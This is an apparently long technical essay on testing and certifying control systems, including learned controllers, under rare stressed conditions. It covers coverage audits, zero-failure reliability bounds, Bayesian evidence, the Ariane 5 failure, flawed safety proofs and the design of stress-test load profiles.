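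UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition came out in 2023, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe. The argument has to address the standard's long lists of hazards and conditions, and an applicant who considers one irrelevant has to explain why. That makes it harder to overlook faults or unusual conditions, but the standard does not set pass marks for the product's performance.

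The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against predefined metrics and probability thresholds, and to make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The provider chooses the thresholds. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In aviation, the Act applies through aviation law, and EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to the high-risk requirements. An admission controller for an ordinary online shop would probably not count as high-risk.

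Practitioners are also unsure how much testing is enough. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked staff at a carmaker which problems in testing automated driving most needed research. Six of the twelve proposed questions were about completeness, including which coverage measures would define "enough testing". One of the two top-rated questions was how to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end system, in which a learned model handles the whole task from sensors to driving commands. The researchers' search on this question found 159 papers, and they judged only one relevant. The study covered one company, five people rated the questions, and the search excluded work not explicitly about end-to-end systems. Still, an applicant looking for an established coverage measure for end-to-end driving will find little to use.

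### Auditing the 3,000 hours

An auditor can start with the existing logs. The auditor divides the operating domain into cells, counts the test episodes in each, and checks which parts of the system were active there.

The cell boundaries should follow the system's limits. The admission controller should have one boundary at 95 requests a second, where stress begins, and another at 98, above which it has to refuse requests. Cells of equal width, such as 80 to 100, would mix hours that need no intervention with hours that do. The auditor should also count episodes instead of measurements, because an hour-long surge logged every second produces 3,600 measurements but only one observation of how the controller handles a surge.

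Suppose that the simulator picked one arrival rate for each hour and kept it steady. The audit might give the following result.

| Arrivals per second | Test hours | Hours with any refusals | Hours in which the fallback acted | Failed hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 1,310 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 to 80 | 1,420 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 to 90 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 to 95 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 to 98 | 0 | – | – | – |
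| Above 98 | 0 | – | – | – |

The table uses dashes because a zero in the last column of an empty row would look like a success, although there were no hours in which the controller could have failed. Even careful testers could end up with this table. If they drew 3,000 hours at random from the nominal distribution, they had about a 74% chance of drawing no stressed hour.

The third and fourth columns are as informative as the second. The controller never refused a request, and the fallback controller, the simpler rule meant to take over when the main one is unreliable, never ran. Any alarm meant to warn of a growing queue is also untested. The admitted share was always 100%, so the actuator technically spent all 3,000 hours at a limit. An auditor who counted only time at a limit might conclude that the tests covered saturation very well, even though the controller never had to act.

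The number of cells grows quickly with more variables. Three levels for each of the seven variables give 3⁷, or 2,187, cells. Even 3,000 hours of testing spread evenly would give each cell only about 1.4 hours, and nearly all the hours of ordinary operation fall in a few cells. A more modest aim is to cover every pair of levels, such as high demand with a long telemetry delay. The 21 pairs of variables have nine combinations each, or 189 in total, and 18 well-chosen tests can in principle include them all. A tester will need more in practice, because queue length cannot be set as freely as arrival rate, and because some failures need three or more conditions at once.

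Weiser's tests of the solar aircraft show how an audit can improve a test suite. He ran simulated flights at several altitudes and speeds, and measured which parts of the control software they executed. Ordinary flight did not reach every decision in the code. For example, some code ran only at airspeeds outside the normal range. He designed his fault and wind-shear tests mainly to reach what ordinary flight had missed. The fault tests made up only about 6% of the final suite, but without adverse conditions some paths through the software would have gone untested.

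### Varied inputs and unvaried states

Many different test inputs can leave a system in much the same internal state. Between 10 and 90 arrivals a second, demand grows ninefold, but by the queueing formula the average number of requests in the service only rises from about 0.1 to 9. The controller does the same thing throughout. Changing the customers, the times of day or the order of requests would make the inputs more varied without making the controller refuse anything.

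Sometimes the test equipment prevents stress. A tester might set a load generator to 150 requests a second for a service that can handle 100, while a gateway in front of the service caps traffic at 90. The test plan lists an overload, but the controller never receives one. The same can happen with a load generator that simulates 40 users, each of whom waits for a reply before sending another request, because the service then never holds more than 40 requests. Even if the users send their next requests instantly and the service runs at its full 100 a second, the mean response time is 40/100, or 0.4 seconds, so no controller could fail this test. An auditor should therefore take demand from measurements at the controller's input and compare them with the settings in the test plan.

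A good main controller keeps the system away from its limits, so tests of it rarely exercise the fallback. To find out whether the fallback works, testers have to start the system in a bad state or make the main controller malfunction.

Code coverage helps with hand-written software, because different situations usually run different code. It helps much less with a neural network, which performs nearly the same calculations for every input. Testing the learned admission controller for a single quiet hour could execute every line of the program that runs it.

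### Reaching a cell without testing it

Complete code coverage does not rule out failure. Weiser's test suite reached 100% on three measures: it ran every part of the control software, took every decision each way, and showed that each condition within a decision could change the outcome by itself. Some gust tests still failed because the aircraft left its permitted range before the controls could respond. A later automated search varied gusts, altitude, speed and errors in the aerodynamic model together, and found worse combinations, not all of which the suite had tested. In one, the load on the aircraft reached 2.39 times gravity against a limit of 2. In others, the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed or fell below its stall speed.

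A test can also be too easy to pass. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car approaching a green light at a speed and distance that let it through without changing its behaviour. A careful autopilot and a reckless one both pass. They call such an undeserved pass false acceptance, and argue that a good test should force an observable change in the vehicle's behaviour. False rejection is the opposite error, in which a test demands something the system cannot physically do. For example, if 120 requests arrive each second and the test requires serving them all within half a second, even a perfect controller will fail.

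Li and colleagues raise the harder problem of whether a pass in one condition is evidence of a pass in neighbouring ones. Testers often assume that an autopilot that passes a difficult test would also pass an easier version, and that one that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it from a point partway through. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested did not satisfy these assumptions. If this is typical, one pass in a cell is weak evidence about the rest of the cell, and passing at 120 requests a second doesn't guarantee passing at 110. Running several tests in each cell is then as important as filling the empty cells.

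How the system entered a cell also matters, because a controller's running total of errors depends on what happened before the surge, so the log should include time spent at a limit and time since the last overload.

### Ariane 5's first flight

Evidence from one operating domain can look convincing in another if nobody compares the two. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

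The software ran in the unit that measures the rocket's motion. One routine served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as quickly as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

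Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor, because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true for Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. In closed-loop tests of the whole rocket, simulated output replaced the real unit. When investigators later ran the software with data from the flight, it failed in the same way.

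The unit had performed well on Ariane 4, but at a different range of horizontal velocities. Dividing horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds of flight into cells, and marking which ones the tests had reached, would have shown that the tests had reached none of the cells in Ariane 5's range. People still might not have acted on this, since the routine had no function in flight and few people would have thought to audit it.

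### A proof that did not need the controller

Formal proofs can have the same problem. They cover every case in the model, but the model can leave out the cases in which the controller matters. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle. One program drives the car and requests an acceleration. A safety controller checks the request and brakes hard if it classifies the request as dangerous.

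The safety controller is faulty. It checks only that the car will not have passed the obstacle by the end of the next time step:

distance to obstacle ≥ vT + AT²/2

Here v is the speed, T the length of the step and A the maximum acceleration the driving program can request. Suppose the car is at rest one metre from the obstacle, T is one second and A is 2 metres per second squared. The right-hand side is one metre, so the controller allows the request. If the driving program then accelerates at 1.8 metres per second squared, the car ends the step 10 centimetres from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 metres per second. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 54 centimetres to stop.

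Selvaraj and colleagues nevertheless proved this controller safe under two assumptions, using a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The first assumption is that the obstacle is never closer than the car's braking distance, which is reasonable because no controller could avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of the bumper. The second is that the driving program never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance in one step. Together these guarantee that the car stops short of the obstacle, whatever the safety controller does. But the modelled car starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so the second assumption prevents it from ever moving.

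A common sanity check is to prove that the model allows at least one successful run. This check misses the error because a car that never moves counts as a successful run. Selvaraj and colleagues suggest removing the controller and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, as it does here, the original proof did not verify the controller.

This check doesn't find every such error. Without the second assumption, the faulty controller still passes, for a different reason. When the car gets too close, the first assumption forces the model to move the obstacle further away at the next step, so the supposedly stationary obstacle retreats. The remedy is to require that the obstacle can stay put in every state the proof treats as safe. Selvaraj and colleagues then corrected the controller, so that it also leaves room to brake after the next step:

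distance to obstacle ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

B is the braking rate. With the same numbers, the car needs 1.67 metres, so the controller overrides the request at one metre. This version passed the proof with both kinds of error ruled out.

The same check works for tests. In each of his disturbance tests, Weiser also ran the aircraft with the controller switched off, and marked the test as failed if the controller did not reduce the effect of the disturbance. For the admission controller, switching it off means admitting every request. At a steady rate below 95 a second, the mean response time stays below 200 milliseconds, so all 3,000 hours pass without a controller. Hours at 96 or 97 would count as stressed, but they would also pass without one. At 120, the service would fail without a controller, so a pass there would be evidence that the controller had prevented the failure.

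## What a test record without failures supports

Suppose the admission controller fails in a share p of test hours, and the hours are independent. The chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A controller that fails in one hour in 100 has a 37% chance of getting through 100 hours without a failure, but practically no chance of getting through 3,000, so a clean record of only 100 hours is weak evidence.

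To find an upper limit on p, the tester looks for the value at which the clean record would have been a stroke of luck. For 95% confidence, that means a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − confidence

Solving for p gives the limit:

upper limit = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/n)

At 95% confidence this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 hours the exact formula gives 0.000998 and the approximation gives 0.001, or one failed hour in 1,000.

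The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of test campaigns this long would end without a failure. It is not the probability that this controller's rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what people had reason to believe about the controller before the tests.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the simulator replayed just 300 traffic patterns ten times each to a controller that always responds to the same pattern in the same way, the 3,000 hours would amount to 300 tests and the limit would be 1%. Salako and Zhao (2022) drop this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

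The tests also have to resemble service. All 3,000 test hours were ordinary, so the limit of one in 1,000 applies only to ordinary hours, and only if the tests mixed quiet and busy hours in the same proportions as service. Applying the formula to each row of the audit shows how unevenly the evidence is spread.

| Arrivals per second | Hours without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) |
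|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 1,310 | 0.23% |
| 50 to 80 | 1,420 | 0.21% |
| 80 to 90 | 240 | 1.2% |
| 90 to 95 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 95 to 98 | 0 | 100% |
| Above 98 | 0 | 100% |

In the last two rows n is zero, and (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 whatever p is, so the record rules nothing out.

### The share of stressed hours

If s is the share of hours that are stressed, the overall failure rate has two parts:

overall rate = (1 − s) × ordinary rate + s × stressed rate

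A controller that fails in every stressed hour adds s, the fraction of hours that are stressed, to its average failure rate. If s rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the number of failed hours rises from less than one a year to about 88, even though the controller hasn't changed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest treating an assumption that may not hold cautiously, by estimating how often it holds and counting the system as failing whenever it does not. For the service, this means setting the stressed rate to 1. If s is no more than 0.0001, the overall limit is then about 0.0011, so the 3,000 hours do support a claim about all hours. That might be enough for an online shop, but a controller could meet the same limit and still fail every time it is really needed.

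The value of s, the fraction of service hours that are stressed, also needs evidence. If three years of service logs contain three stressed hours, the best estimate of s is about 0.0001, but at 95% confidence it could be as high as 0.0003, even if the stressed hours occur independently.

If the test hours were drawn at random from service, 3,000 hours without a failure would directly limit the overall failure rate to 0.001, because stressed hours would be as likely to be drawn as any others. But the sample would still have a 74% chance of including no stressed hour, in which case the upper limit on the failure rate in stressed hours would remain 100%. The tester would need 29,956 hours, or nearly three and a half years, for a 95% chance of including at least one stressed hour.

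### One failure in a billion hours

One failed hour in 1,000 is a modest target. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because even that rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission will run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it first fails. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Their calculation assumes that the chance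 of failure per input stays constant. If it varies during a mission, they point out, testers have to estimate it separately for each point of interest, which takes even longer. If it varies with load, testers likewise need a separate estimate for each load of interest.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no earlier opinion should expect after a failure-free test of length t₀:

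chance of a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 3,000 hours without a failure, a controller has a 50% chance of running another 3,000 hours without one and about a 25% chance of running a full year without one. Even these odds assume that conditions stay as they were in the tests. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours would require observing a billion failure-free hours first.

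Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars need more miles because deaths become rarer. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles without one would be sufficient. The problem is therefore confined to rare failures, which often include failures under stress because stressed conditions are themselves rare.

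### Larger fleets, faster simulation, several controllers

A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, asked why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but customers would normally already be using a fleet of that size, so the evidence would come long after approval.

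A larger fleet can provide the missing data on stressed conditions if its members come under stress at different times. One copy of the admission service would take about 67 years to accumulate 59 hours under stress, while 100 copies with unrelated traffic would take about eight months. If a single surge hit all 100 copies at once, it would be closer to one observation than to 100, as when the San Francisco power cut affected many Waymo cars at the same time.

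Simulation is a better answer to the shortage of hours. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing falls to 1.32 years. They set such systems aside because the systems that concern them, such as aircraft controls, process ten or more inputs a second. But if an hour of the admission service takes one second to simulate, a week of computing can simulate about 600,000 random hours, roughly 60 of them stressed.

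Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has eased the statistical limit. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the oracle, the program that decides whether each test passed. These doubts are greatest in the stressed cell, because engineers usually have little data from stressed conditions to check a simulator against. A simulator that never retries refused requests could produce 60 stressed hours without a failure for a service that would collapse in reality.

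According to the same article, what anyone can feasibly demonstrate depends on the claim, the desired confidence and the system, and readers who took the 1993 paper to set a fixed numerical limit misread it. It also argues against engineers who reject failure probabilities for software altogether, and against others who cite the infeasibility of testing as a reason to certify without numbers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a similar middle position, arguing that quantification works in at least one meaningful case but is unlikely to be practical in all of them.

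Another reply is to build several versions of the software separately and let them vote. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two or more should fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli object that no feasible test can establish that the versions fail independently. If joint failures actually happened once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing none. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than independence predicts.

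Littlewood and Strigini partly explain this by noting that some inputs are harder than others for every version. A stressed hour is probably one of those harder inputs. Three controllers trained on fewer than 95 requests a second all have the same gap in their training, so a vote among them is no substitute for tests in the empty cell.

### Evidence from before the tests

Evidence about a controller can also come from outside its tests, such as a simple design or a similar controller that has worked for years. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a distribution of belief about the failure rate before the tests, and updates it with the test results. But somebody has to specify the whole distribution. When tests have produced few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape they assume, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from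 Road Testing* (2019) warns that such assumptions risk "dangerously unsound reasoning".

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

Suppose that an assessor is 80% confident, before any tests, that the admission controller fails in at most one ordinary hour in 10,000. The claim is the weaker one of at most one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 80% of the belief exactly at one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above one in 1,000. After n clean hours, the confidence in the claim is:

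confidence = 0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

This comes to 98% after 3,000 hours. It passes 95% after about 1,730 hours, whereas the zero-failure formula needs 2,995 for the same claim. (The two kinds of confidence differ in meaning, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the saving.)

For stressed hours, n is zero, both powers equal 1, and the answer is 80%, the same as the assessor's initial belief. If that belief came from good performance at ordinary load, no test supports it for stressed conditions. Beliefs based on design analysis also deserve suspicion. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents often turn out to be wrong.

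*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a related method for carrying evidence from one operating domain to another. In its example, a self-driving car has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher in summer. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. When the car also has 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises confidence in the claim about summer reliability from 84.4% to 89.9%, and more winter driving adds little.

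This exchange rate is suitably cautious, but the transfer depends on the new conditions being no worse than the old ones. In the admission service, it would be reasonable if s fell, but not if s rose from 0.0001 to 0.01. Evidence from ordinary hours could never transfer to stressed ones, which are harder by definition. Evidence from hard conditions might transfer to easy ones, but the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested show that this is not safe to assume.

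Operators can also limit early deployment and expand it gradually as safe operation justifies it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach as "confidence bootstrapping". Limiting deployment keeps the risk low while evidence is scarce. For the admission service, however, a one-month first stage would have about a 93% chance of containing no stressed hour. An operator who expanded the service after such a month would again be relying on evidence from ordinary conditions.

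### Fifty-nine stressed hours

Deliberately testing the controller under stressed conditions is the efficient way to learn how often it fails in them. By the zero-failure formula, 59 stressed hours without failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in stressed hours is at most 5%, and 299 show that it is at most 1%. Both numbers are small compared with the 3,000 hours already in the record. If the controller fails in one of the stressed hours, showing that the rate is at most 1% takes 473 hours instead of 299.

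The developers will probably want to correct the controller after a failure. If they do, the count should start again, because tests support a claim only about the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. Littlewood and Strigini note that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper bound on the damage a bad correction could do. Deleting the failed hour from the record and keeping the other 58 would make the calculation meaningless.

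An assessor who combines the ordinary and stressed limits also has to allow for the chance that either is wrong. If each limit has 95% confidence, the assessor can have only 90% confidence that both are right, unless more is known about how their errors are related. For 95% confidence in both together, each limit needs 97.5%, which raises the 59 hours to 72.

The harder requirement is that the stressed hours in the test represent those in service. Suppose 50 of the 59 hours have between 95 and 98 arrivals a second, a load at which the service passes even without a controller. Only the other nine hours test whether the controller refuses enough requests, and nine clean hours leave a limit of 28%. If service has the same mixture, the 5% limit is still correct for stressed hours as a whole, but it is very weak evidence about overload. It would be safer to also require 59 clean hours above 98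 arrivals a second.

With one stressed hour every fourteen months, five years of logs contain only about four, so nobody knows the mixture of conditions well. Littlewood and Strigini had a related doubt about stress testing. They thought it was more useful for finding bugs than for measuring reliability, because nobody understood exactly how load affects a computer's behaviour. A service with a measured capacity is better understood than the software they had in mind, but testers can still misjudge bursts, retries and faults when they choose the 59 hours. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how to combine ordinary and deliberately stressed tests by weighting the results, but the weights depend on the same uncertain frequencies.

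### A statistical certificate for black-box AI

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to certify AI systems whose internal workings an assessor cannot inspect. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. The developer then tests whether the system meets that threshold. The paper's example is a neural network that recognises pedestrians for a car's emergency brake.

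The tester draws images of pedestrians that the network classifies correctly and randomly disturbs each one within the agreed range, for example with glare or sensor noise. For every disturbed image, the tester records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores are normally distributed, or a standard transformation makes them so, the tester can calculate the chance of a score high enough to cause an error. The tester averages this chance over the images and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random sample's average is likely to lie from the true average. The network passes if the total is no higher than the threshold.

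The bound therefore depends on a distribution that the tester constructs by applying random disturbances of a permitted size to sampled images, using only images that the network classifies correctly when undisturbed. To estimate the failure rate in service, Levy and Perl weight the rate for each kind of disturbance by how often that disturbance should occur. This extends the split between ordinary and stressed hours to more conditions, and a rare condition can again have a high failure rate without much effect on the sum. The certificate excludes inputs outside the agreed range, and Levy and Perl accept that it lapses if service conditions change materially.

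Applying the method to the admission controller's 3,000 hours, with disturbances of up to 5 requests a second, would never produce an hour with 120 arrivals. Disturbing single inputs would also miss failures that build up over time in the closed loop.

The threshold in the braking example, one failure in a billion operating hours, seems too strict to verify by testing. Levy and Perl say that the developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they give no figure. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the estimated error rate is zero. The zero-failure formula would require 4.6 billion tests without a failure. Both figures are for an error rate per image, but the threshold is per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any misclassified image counts as a failure,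 the error rate per image must be far below one in a billion.

Estimating such small probabilities from a normal distribution is unreliable, because one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, where an ordinary sample has no observations to check the curve against. In the supporting experiments, on networks of about 300 neurons, the method's results were within 1% of exact calculations. If that means one percentage point, the error could be ten million times as large as the one-in-a-billion threshold. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures and so certify an unsafe system. They present the braking case as a proof of concept, with no test results from a real brake.

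Their first stage is more useful than it appears from these numbers, because it requires an authority to state publicly, before testing begins, what risk is acceptable and which conditions are covered. The authority could set a separate threshold for stressed conditions, which need not be as strict as one in a billion. For a threshold of 1% at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 tests. Counting failures directly requires 299 representative stressed tests, if none fails.

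## Designing stressed test inputs from knowledge of the system

Someone who knows how a service works can directly write test inputs that simulate a stressed hour. These tests are good at exposing failures, but they aren't a random sample of hours in service, so the zero-failure formula doesn't apply even if they all pass.

### From an assumption to an input that breaks it

Testers can derive a test from each assumption behind a controller. For example, the certificate for the admission controller assumes that measurements are no more than two seconds old. Response times break that assumption once requests wait more than two seconds. If the system serves 100 requests a second, a two-second wait requires a queue of 200. If 120 requests arrive each second and all are admitted, an empty queue grows by 20 a second and reaches 200 in ten seconds.

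The test is therefore a surge to 120 that lasts longer than ten seconds. It works only if the controller has not started refusing requests by then, so the tester has to check the log to confirm that the measurements became too old. If they didn't, a pass is no evidence about the assumption.

A learned controller may have no written list of assumptions, but testers can use its training data instead. If training covered only arrivals up to 90 a second, fresh measurements and no faults, each of those limits is an assumption that a stressed test can break.

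### Breaking a straight-line model

Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply this idea to controllers that engineers design with control theory. They identify six assumptions that such engineers usually make:

- Controllers for different quantities, such as a drone's height and its sideways position, do not interfere with each other.
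- Switching between modes of operation does not affect performance.
- The model of the physics is accurate enough.
- The system stays close enough to its usual operating point for a linearised version of that model to hold.
- Rounding errors in the computer do not matter.
- It does not matter that the computer acts in discrete steps.

The study tests the fourth assumption. Linearising a model replaces its curves with straight lines that match them at one operating point. For the admission service, the line matched at 50 requests a second predicts a response time of 38 milliseconds at 95 requests a second, where the curve gives 200 milliseconds. Mandrioli and colleagues consider actuator saturation the most common reason that linear models of physical systems stop working.

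They chose this assumption partly because testers already have methods for rounding and timing errors but must check the accuracy of the physics separately for each system. They also argue that a controller that works only in a narrow range on its own is unlikely to do better when other controllers interfere or modes change.

The input in each test is the value that the controller should achieve over time, such as the height of a drone:

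desired value at time t = amplitude × shape(speed × t)

The shape is a repeating pattern, such as a square wave that jumps between two heights or a sawtooth that climbs steadily and then drops. The amplitude sets the size of the movement and the speed sets how quickly the pattern repeats, so a tester can increase either one without changing the other or the shape.

Any such pattern is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. A linear system can shrink, enlarge or delay those waves, but it cannot add new frequencies, so the method uses new frequencies in the output to detect when the linear model has stopped working. The degree of non-linearity is the size of the largest new wave in the output divided by the size of the largest wave in the input. Mandrioli and colleagues set the limit at 15%.

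They illustrate the measure with a simple model of a drone whose motors can push with at most 2 newtons. When the desired height jumps by 1.5 metres every 5 seconds, the motors saturate briefly but the drone still follows the desired height, and the degree of non-linearity is 1%. When it jumps by 3.5 metres every 2.5 seconds, the drone overshoots by a metre, its path becomes a triangular wave, and the degree of non-linearity is 16%.

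The method first uses sine waves, the gentlest inputs, to search at each speed for the amplitude at which the degree passes 15%. It discards larger amplitudes as trivially too hard. The main tests use four other shapes (square, sawtooth, triangular and trapezoidal) and concentrate on amplitudes just below that bound.

The researchers ran 30,187 tests on seven simulated systems. One was the height controller of the Crazyflie, a small open-source drone. Five were versions of an electric motor with different kinds of friction and play in the gears, and the last was the height controller of a light aircraft. Depending on the test, the actuators were saturated 0% to 95% of the time, so the inputs covered both sides of the boundary.

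The largest and fastest inputs were not always the worst. Above about one cycle a second, the drone's motors were saturated almost constantly, but many of these tests had a low degree of non-linearity because the drone barely responded to such quick changes. On the motor, large, slow movements were worse. They pushed the position sensor to the end of its range, and the controller could not bring the motor back, so the sensor stayed saturated for the rest of the test. Almost all the sawtooth tests on the motor exceeded the limit or came close to it, probably because a sawtooth contains more significant frequencies than the other shapes. Play in the gears and simple friction appeared in almost every test, which suggests that ordinary operation already exercises them.

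The measure missed failures in several sawtooth tests, where hitting the ground restricted the drone's movement without adding new frequencies. The researchers noticed because the drone seemed to respond more slowly in those tests than in tests with other input shapes, and a linear system's speed of response should not depend on the shape of the input. Software testers call such an expected relationship between tests a metamorphic relation. It is useful when nobody knows the exact right answer for any single test.

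The evaluation compares shapes and systems, but it doesn't compare the method with random testing or another generator. It therefore shows that the method reaches the boundary, but not that it does so more efficiently. The researchers also built the drone and motor models themselves, although the aircraft model came from elsewhere and gave similar results. An input that breaks the linear model takes the controller into conditions where the theory no longer guarantees anything. This doesn't necessarily cause a failure, and only a test can show what happens.

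### A family of load profiles

The same approach works for the admission service, with arrivals in place of desired heights. A basic set of inputs might look like this.

| Profile | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 80 to 120 arrivals a second at once, after a quiet hour | Slow reactions, and a running total of errors built up in the quiet hour |
| Ramp | 80 to 120 over 20 minutes | Alarms that respond only to sudden changes |
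| Burst | 300 a second for five seconds, otherwise 80 | Averages that hide short peaks |
| Oscillation | 60 and 120 in alternate minutes | Corrections that come too late |
| Overload and recovery | 120 for a minute, then 90 until the queue clears | Backlogs and retries that outlast the surge |
| Telemetry fault | 120 while the queue reading is delayed, frozen or missing | Reliance on old readings, or a missing reading treated as zero |
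| Correlated demand | 100 copies of the service rise from 60 to 90 together | Overload of something they share |

A ramp can be harder to detect than a step of the same size. Suppose an alarm sounds when the arrival rate exceeds its average over the last ten minutes by 20 a second. The step sets it off immediately. The ramp raises the rate by only 2 a second each minute, so the rate never gets more than about 10 a second above the average, and the alarm doesn't sound even when the rate reaches 120 a second.

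The burst leaves 1,000 requests waiting, enough for a ten-second delay, but the average for that minute is only about 98 requests a second. A controller that reads one-minute averages would detect little wrong.

An oscillating input does the most damage when it changes about as often as the controller measures and corrects. Suppose the controller sets the admitted share of requests once a minute, aiming to admit 95 a second if arrivals stay as they were in the previous minute. It works well at a steady 60 or a steady 120 requests a second. If arrivals alternate between the two every minute, it admits everything in the busy minute, and a queue of 1,200 builds up. It then refuses about a fifth of requests in the quiet minute, when the service could handle them all. If arrivals changed every hour, the admitted share would be wrong for only one minute in 60. If they changed every second, the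 controller would measure a steady average of 90, and the queue would grow by only about 20 before shrinking again. Similarly, the friction in one version of the study's motor differed most from the linear model at an intermediate frequency, close to the fastest that the controller could follow.

As with Waymo's cars, a test of correlated demand needs more than one copy. If 100 copies share a database that can handle 8,000 requests a second, the database can serve them at 60 requests a second each (6,000 in total) but would be overloaded at 90 each (9,000 in total), even though every copy is still below its own stress boundary of 95.

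### Failures that need a combination

Testers often start from ordinary conditions and change one variable at a time, because any failure is then easy to explain. But some failures only happen when two things go wrong together. If the controller takes a while to notice a surge, the queue it allows is roughly:

backlog = (arrivals − capacity) × delay before the controller responds

With 120 arrivals a second and a five-second delay, the backlog is 100 requests, or one second of waiting. With 90 arrivals a second and a one-minute delay, there is almost no backlog. With 120 arrivals a second and a one-minute delay, the backlog is 1,200 requests and the wait is 12 seconds. The first two tests would look reassuring because each raises only one variable and keeps the other low.

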